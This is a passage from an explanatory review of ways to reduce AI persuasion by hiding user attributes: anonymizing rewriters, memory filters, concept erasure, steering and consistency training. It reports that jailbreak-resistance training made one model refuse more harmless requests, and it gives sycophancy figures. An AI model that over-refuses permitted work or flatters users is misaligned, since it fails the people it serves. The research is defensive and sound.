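3. The first model guesses again from the new text, and the process repeats until it can't guess or reaches a set number of rounds.

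With GPT-4 in both roles, the share of correct guesses fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Readers gave the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for meaning, far higher scores than they gave the redacted ones. The explained guesses were important to this result, since GPT-4 did worse after five rounds without them than after two rounds with them.

A later method, from *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tries to keep the personal facts that a writer needs. It first has a model identify the purposes of a text, then limits how much the rewritten version may reveal about each attribute. For the metformin question, such a system might keep the kidney disease and hide the age. The table compares the approaches on one set of Reddit-style texts, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both rewriting methods. Except in the last row, the figures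 are the percentage of correct guesses.

| Attribute | Original text | Azure redaction | Staab and colleagues' method | Purpose-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 57.4 | 34.7 | 23.1 | 20.4 |
| Location | 59.3 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Age | 50.0 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| Gender | 89.0 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| Income | 73.6 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| All eight attributes | 65.0 | 41.1 | 36.5 | 35.3 |
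| Usefulness of the text (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The purpose-based method hid about as much as the older one and changed the text less. The usefulness score depends partly on how much of the original wording is kept, which explains how Azure's barely readable texts could score 0.83. None of these scores measures whether a chatbot would answer the rewritten text well. For example, "How is metformin dosed?" is a readable version of the nurse's question, but it could get her the wrong dose.

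The rewriter also needs the original message, so if it runs on a company's server, the company still receives the full text. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite text on the user's own device. They report that it removes substantially more private information than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude does, with a comparable or better balance of privacy and usefulness.

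They trained the rewriter to keep another model from guessing information about the user. When they penalized only correct guesses, the rewriter learned to disguise clues well enough to mislead that model, but a stronger model could still use them. When they penalized every confident guess, right or wrong, the rewriter learned to remove the clues instead.

### Why hidden attributes leak back

Gender and income were still easy to guess after rewriting, because clues to them are spread throughout the text. Staab and colleagues describe a woman who wrote about her preferred shade of lipstick. The rewriter removed every mention of her sex, but GPT-4 still guessed it correctly from the topic. Similarly, a question about metformin has to name the drug, which suggests that the nurse has diabetes. The spelling "anaemia" suggests British English, and a complaint about night-shift pay suggests the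 writer's job.

Weak clues can also combine to show that a user is probably a health worker, even after a redaction tool deletes the word "nurse". Suppose 5% of people who ask about metformin are health workers, and that 40% of health workers but only 1% of other people would write "titrate", meaning to adjust a dose gradually. Using that word raises the probability that the writer is a health worker from 5% to 68%. If health workers are also six times as likely to mention eGFR, and the two clues are independent within each group, mentioning it as well raises the probability to 93%.

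Some correct guesses need no clues from the text. If 70% of the writers in a dataset are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time, so rewriting the text can't push a sensible guesser's accuracy much below that. This may explain part of the results for gender and income, and why GPT-4 could still name 46.1% of writers' countries but only 1.3% of their cities after three rounds of rewriting. A persuader learns nothing about an individual from a guess it would make about everyone.

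*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that anonymization can reduce the available clues but can't prevent inference. Its defence adds text designed to make a model refuse to guess attributes. This could block an explicit request for a profile but might not stop a model from using the same clues while it answers another question.

Hiding personal attributes also leaves the model largely able to respond to what the user says. Suppose the nurse adds that she stopped taking metformin because it upset her stomach. The model needs this to suggest asking her doctor about a slow-release version, but a persuader can use it to promote a rival drug. A rewriter that preserves the meaning of her message will keep this reason. It therefore removes traits, which have added little to persuasion in most trials, but leaves in the objections that a persuader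 most needs to answer.

### Telling the model to disregard personal facts

An instruction doesn't remove anything from the model's input, so it can change what the model does with the information but not what the model could infer from it. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several instructions on five models. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful uses. A more detailed instruction, which an automated process had developed from examples of failures, gave a better balance. It told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

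The layout of the memories also affects how the model uses them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories under headings such as health, employment and finance. Across seven models, this reduced the misuse of irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling from 96.5% to around 95%. The grouping worked less well for memories that belonged under more than one heading. For example, "works as a nurse" belongs under employment, but it also suggests how much medical detail the user can follow.

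Developers would also find it hard to check whether a model had obeyed. An answer may depend on the nurse's illness without ever mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that facts models were told to protect can still influence their ordinary answers.

### Releasing only what the task needs

A filter can instead decide which facts reach the model. The simplest kind scores how similar each stored memory is to the question and passes on those above a threshold. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a strict threshold cut the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But it also raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, which made the setup almost equivalent to having no memory. Using a second model to select memories cut misuse from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use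 helpful memories from 19% to 27%, but hardly changed sycophancy.

Other work follows contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the context. The CIMemories benchmark labels invented facts as necessary or inappropriate for particular tasks. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains, a loan application needs the user's income but not their medical history. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model had leaked about 26% of attributes inappropriately after 48 tasks. Additional training kept the figure below 5%, but this changes the model as well as its input.

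This benchmark checks whether a fact about the user appears in the model's response, such as an email to a landlord. A persuader can use a fact without mentioning it, as Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to do. A model could therefore pass the test and still choose arguments to suit the user's illness.

For persuasion, the filter would have to release facts about the user when the model explains and withhold them when it persuades. That requires judging which task is under way, and people seldom say. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) tested two systems that could follow instructions about which of a user's preferences to remember. When users only implied their purpose, leakage of preferences the systems should have ignored rose from 10.5% to 29.4% in one system and from 6.1% to 12.5% in the other.

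Many conversations also combine the two tasks. After the explanation of metformin, the nurse might ask whether she should switch to another drug. The kidney limits are then part of the explanation and perhaps also the best argument for switching. Her illness has already been mentioned, so the filter would have to delete it from earlier messages, and the model might no longer understand what "another drug" should treat. When a text has several purposes, the method by Shen and colleagues allows each attribute only the lowest exposure that any of those purposes permits. That rule would hide her illness from a model advising her about medicine. A rule that released a fact whenever any purpose needed it would also reveal her illness to the persuader.

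Even an accurate filter would make many mistakes if persuasion were uncommon. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests involve persuasion, the rest ask for explanations, and the filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would withhold user information from 95 persuasive requests and 45 explanations, so about a third of the requests it restricted would be explanations. It would also miss five persuasive requests.

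The two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. Hiding a user's kidney disease from a model that is explaining a medicine could lead to a dangerous dose, whereas giving a persuasive model a typical fact about the user adds little to its average effect. When the task is unclear, a filter should therefore release facts that affect safety. It should withhold facts about grief, debt or loneliness, which could make a few people much easier to pressure, unless the user has asked for help with them. This rule depends less on guessing the task, but someone still has to decide which facts to release and which to withhold.

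## Removing user attributes inside the model

Redacting or rewriting a user's text still leaves clues to their attributes, so a developer could instead let the model read everything and target its estimate of those attributes, either by editing its activations or by training it to answer everyone alike. Both approaches require access to the model's internals or training, so someone who only chats with a commercial assistant can't use them.

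### Projecting an attribute out

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen attribute from them. The simplest version finds the direction in which activations differ between, for example, older and younger users, and removes whatever lies along it. If x is the list of activations and w is a direction of length 1, the edited activations are

x′ = x − (w·x)w

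Here w·x measures how far x extends along w. Real models use thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose age lies along (0.6, 0.8) and expertise along (0, 1), so that an expert's activations differ from a novice's by (0, 1). For this difference, w·x is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and removing age leaves

(0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36)

This has a length of 0.6, so the expertise direction keeps only 60% of its original length. The practical loss could be larger, because if later layers of the model read expertise from the second number, the difference they receive falls from 1 to 0.36. The expertise direction would keep its full length only if the two directions were at right angles.

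When two attributes are correlated among real users, hiding one completely makes the other harder to identify, whichever direction is removed. Suppose 10% of the women who use a chatbot are nurses, compared with 2% of the men. Activations that identified every nurse would also carry some information about gender, because a nurse is more likely than other users to be a woman. Hiding gender completely therefore means identifying nurses less accurately.

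One projection may also leave the attribute readable. *Iterative nullspace projection*, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction it used, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this because several directions can each capture part of the attribute, but every round removes more of the activations, including parts that other tasks may need. For gender in word representations, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that projecting out the difference between group averages once hid the attribute about as well as 35 rounds and changed the other words' representations less.

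### How LEACE limits the change

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one well-chosen edit can be enough. It proves that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average activations. Many edits would make the averages equal, and the LEACE method picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. The formula is

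r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part linked to the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In the two-number example, suppose the numbers are uncorrelated across users and have variances of 1 and 4. The second number varies a lot for reasons other than age, so a high value there is weaker evidence of age, and LEACE subtracts less in response. The difference between expert and novice becomes about (−0.23, 0.69). The second number keeps 69% of the difference instead of 36%, and the average squared change across all users falls from 2.92 to 1.92. Older and younger users still have equal averages.

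A developer can also choose a task to protect when hiding an attribute. SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), does this by preserving the relationship between the activations and that task. In the example, it could keep expertise at full strength, but whatever the first number represented would then look like a lack of expertise. This is because an edit that turns (0.6, 0.8) into zero and leaves (0, 1) unchanged has to turn (1, 0) into about (0, −1.33).

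The measured loss in performance from LEACE depends heavily on what it removes. In one test, researchers erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model that mainly represents text instead of writing it. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose back to 0.158. Any training after the edit could similarly teach a model to use the information the edit left behind.

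Erasing part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, was much more damaging. With this information removed at every layer, LLaMA 7B's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Neither this test nor the gender test shows whether an estimate of what a user knows would be as dispensable as gender was for predicting professions, or as important as grammar is for writing.

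The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that, along one direction, half the experts have a value of 1 and half have −1, while every novice has 0. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give everyone the same probability of being an expert. But squaring the value would identify every expert. A language model contains many nonlinear steps, so it might still use an attribute that LEACE has hidden from linear classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, an edit can't in general block every nonlinear classifier without doing damage.

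Newer methods are also designed to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that removing gender from biographies reduced the accuracy of predicting professions less with representations from LLaMA and DeepSeek models than with BERT's. With DeepSeek's representations, and with profession labels to guide what the method preserved, accuracy fell only mildly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method that needs no such labels. On BERT's representations, it improved profession accuracy by roughly 13 and 18 percentage points in comparisons at about the same level of erasure. These results are encouraging, but classifying a finished representation is much easier than holding a conversation, in which the model forms a new estimate of the user with every message.

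### Adversarial training

Erasure can also happen during training. In adversarial training, a classifier called the adversary learns to predict the attribute from a model's internal representation, while the model learns to do its main task and make the adversary fail. This gives no mathematical guarantee that the attribute is gone, because the adversary's failure shows only that one classifier failed to predict it.

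Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that that failure can be misleading. They trained small neural networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to guess the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. After training, they froze each network and trained a new classifier on its representations to predict the same attribute. Chance accuracy was 50% for each attribute.

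| Main task and hidden attribute | Main-task accuracy, before and after | Attribute accuracy of the new classifier, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, so the removal looked perfect. The new classifier reached 56.0% with the same design and data, and 59.7% on tweets that the adversarial training had not used. It may have done better because it was trained on a fixed representation, whereas the adversary was trained on one that kept changing as the network was trained against it. Using five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but no variant removed the attributes completely.

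These networks were tiny by current standards, so their exact figures are weak evidence about today's models. But a developer who claims to have removed user attributes from a model should still test it by training new classifiers after the removal, rather than citing results from the classifier that the model was trained to defeat.

### Steering the estimate to a neutral value

Setting an attribute's reading to zero may not make it neutral. If readings run from 2 for a novice to 6 for an expert, zero would look like an extreme novice. Steering to a neutral value avoids this by moving the reading to a chosen level m:

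x′ = x − (w·x − m)w

The neutral level could come from conversations that give no clue about the user. Unlike LEACE, this method may leave other directions that reveal the attribute. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral.

Most published work steers towards a particular group instead. Chen and colleagues let users adjust the estimates on their dashboard. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that stereotyped hobbies or foods sometimes changed a model's estimate of a user's gender, even after the user had stated their gender. Steering with the weights of linear probes moved the estimate back towards the stated identity. Their probes also had a "no information" class, which a developer could use as a neutral target.

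Yan, Wu and Le (2026) came closer to a neutral user in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa and one without, and asked five open models to recommend five films after each. They used the difference between a model's activations in the two conversations as a direction for the cue. In the conditions where recommendations changed most, larger internal differences generally went with larger changes in recommendations (correlations of up to 0.87).

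They then projected the direction out of three of the models while those models were answering. This could suppress the cue's influence while largely preserving scores on general benchmarks. It worked at least as well as telling the models to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. However, its ability to remove one attribute's influence without affecting another's varied greatly between models and attributes. One possible reason, suggested by the worked example, is that overlapping directions can't be removed separately.

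Their results also give reason to doubt that the baseline is neutral. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed every model's recommendations, but cues associated with white users changed none significantly. One explanation is that the models' default recommendations already resemble those they give white users. Steering everyone to that default would treat people alike but might suit some better than others.

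Expertise and demographics overlap inside real models. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found an expertise direction by averaging a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences a novice might write. Pushing Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B along this direction raised the reading level of their answers to questions about work, and pushing the other way lowered it. Stating only a user's demographic group also changed the internal expertise score, often without a visible change in reading level.

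Some of that overlap reflects stereotypes. If a model rates a user as less expert because she has a low income, removing the influence of income could improve its explanations, yet the worked example would count this correction as a loss. Erasure makes explanations worse only to the extent that the attribute is accurate evidence of what the user understands.

The same direction also affected decisions. Fuentes and Mueller had Gemma-2-2B assess 111 CVs for an IT job. It recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without steering, 74.6% when they pushed towards expertise, and 24.8% when they pushed away from it. One internal estimate can therefore influence both how a model explains and how it judges people. This makes it more plausible that explanation and persuasion share estimates too, though a hiring decision is not an attempt to persuade.

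### Training for the same answer

Consistency training leaves the user's details in place and teaches the model to answer as if they were absent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce sycophancy in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They took a question, added a remark in which the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to respond as it had to the original question. A second version trained the model's activations, instead of its output, to match those for the original question.

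Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on the words did not reduce accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and slightly raised it in two of the larger models. In a preliminary test, copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, without training, raised the share of questions it answered without sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Training the model to match those activations raised the share to only 64%, so the trained model had learned just part of the intended behaviour.

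Training the model to answer both questions in the same words did not make its internal states more alike, and in Gemma 3 4B it moved the activations for the two questions further apart. A model can therefore learn not to act on information that it still represents, even prominently. This would be separability in use without separability in mechanism, as defined at the start. The model may also still respond to cues unlike those in its training.

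To apply the method to user attributes, a developer would need pairs of messages that differ only in the attribute. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains instructions for making such pairs in an automated audit. A model removes demographic details and the user's opinions unless the task needs them, a fresh copy answers the new version, and its reply is compared with the original reply. Deciding what the task needs is again the hard part. Removing the kidney disease from the metformin question, for example, would train a model to give dangerous advice consistently.

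A student's wrong answer poses the same problem. If the nurse says she expects to need regular blood tests on apixaban, a model trained to ignore her opinion may describe the correct monitoring without noticing that she is thinking of warfarin. A tutor needs her belief as evidence of a misconception, even though it is a distraction in a test of factual accuracy. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. They found a related side effect when they trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. On one test, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own responses cut successful attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests.

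*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a lighter intervention. The method averages the difference in activations between questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion, then adds or subtracts a multiple of that average just before the model answers. A developer could switch this off for tutoring, whereas consistency training changes the model for every task unless the training examples teach it when to ignore the user's opinion.

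### Would a less persuasive model be worse at other things?

Blinding removes personal facts from persuasion, but a developer could also try to train a model to be less persuasive in general. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, suspect that this "could easily degrade model performance more broadly", because persuasion is close to creative writing and argument. They consider it more plausible that developers would train models to refuse to persuade in sensitive areas such as politics.

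This was a remark about the study's limitations, not a finding. The trial, run in the spring of 2024 with 25,982 American participants, compared political messages from 24 models. It did not train any of them to be less persuasive. The erasure, steering and consistency studies above didn't test the idea either.

One result from the trial makes it more credible. Of the features the researchers measured, the only significant predictor of a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. After they adjusted for this, larger models were no longer significantly more persuasive. If messages persuade mostly by being clear and relevant, training that made them less persuasive could also make explanations less clear. But this is a correlation, and the best models already had perfect scores on this measure, so it can't explain differences between them.

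Consistency training reduced sycophancy without lowering scores on a knowledge test, which is weak evidence that persuasion can be separated from tutoring and explanation. The evidence is weak because a sycophantic model yields to the user's views, whereas a persuasive model changes them. A more direct test would train a model to change users' attitudes less, then measure the quality of its writing and arguments and how much its students learn.

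### A joint experiment on persuasion and tutoring

None of the studies of erasure, steering or consistency training above blinded a model and then measured both persuasion and learning in people. Doing so would require an open model, so that researchers could edit its activations, and four versions of it:

- the unchanged model
- one without its estimates of identity, such as age, gender, ethnicity, income and personality
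- one without its estimate of what the user knows about the topic
- one without an equal number of random directions, to show how much damage any edit does

Every participant would give the model the same short profile and then talk with one randomly chosen version of it. The model would try to persuade some participants to support the hospital merger and teach others how to take a blood thinner. It would read their replies in every condition. Researchers would measure attitude change against a group that had an unrelated conversation, and learning with a test taken without AI. They would take both measurements immediately and again a month later.

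Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would train new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the edited activations. They would also check whether the model's answers still differed when only the user's identity changed. If identity still influenced the answers, finding no effect on people would be weak evidence about the effects of blinding.

The main comparison is between removing identity and removing random directions:

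| Persuasion | Learning | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Strong evidence for separability, since blinding limits persuasion and spares teaching |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither task needs identity, so blinding is safe but has little effect on persuasion |
| Falls | Falls | Evidence against separability for these attributes |
| Unchanged | Falls | Blinding harms teaching without limiting persuasion |

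Removing the model's estimate of the user's knowledge would test whether tutoring and persuasion depend on the same information. If the tutor uses this estimate, removing it should reduce learning. If removing it also reduced persuasion more than removing random directions did, both tasks would depend on the estimate, and a developer couldn't remove it to limit persuasion without also harming tutoring. If only learning fell, the model could persuade without the estimate.

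"Unchanged" needs a definition set in advance, because a small trial can miss a real loss. Detecting a one-point fall in persuasion would again take about 3,500 people per version. About 1,600 per version would usually be enough to rule out a learning loss of 0.1 standard deviations, if there was truly none. With a control group for persuasion, the whole experiment would need about 24,000 people. Even that would probably be too few to detect the loss of a benefit as small as the one personal data brought in the Levers study.
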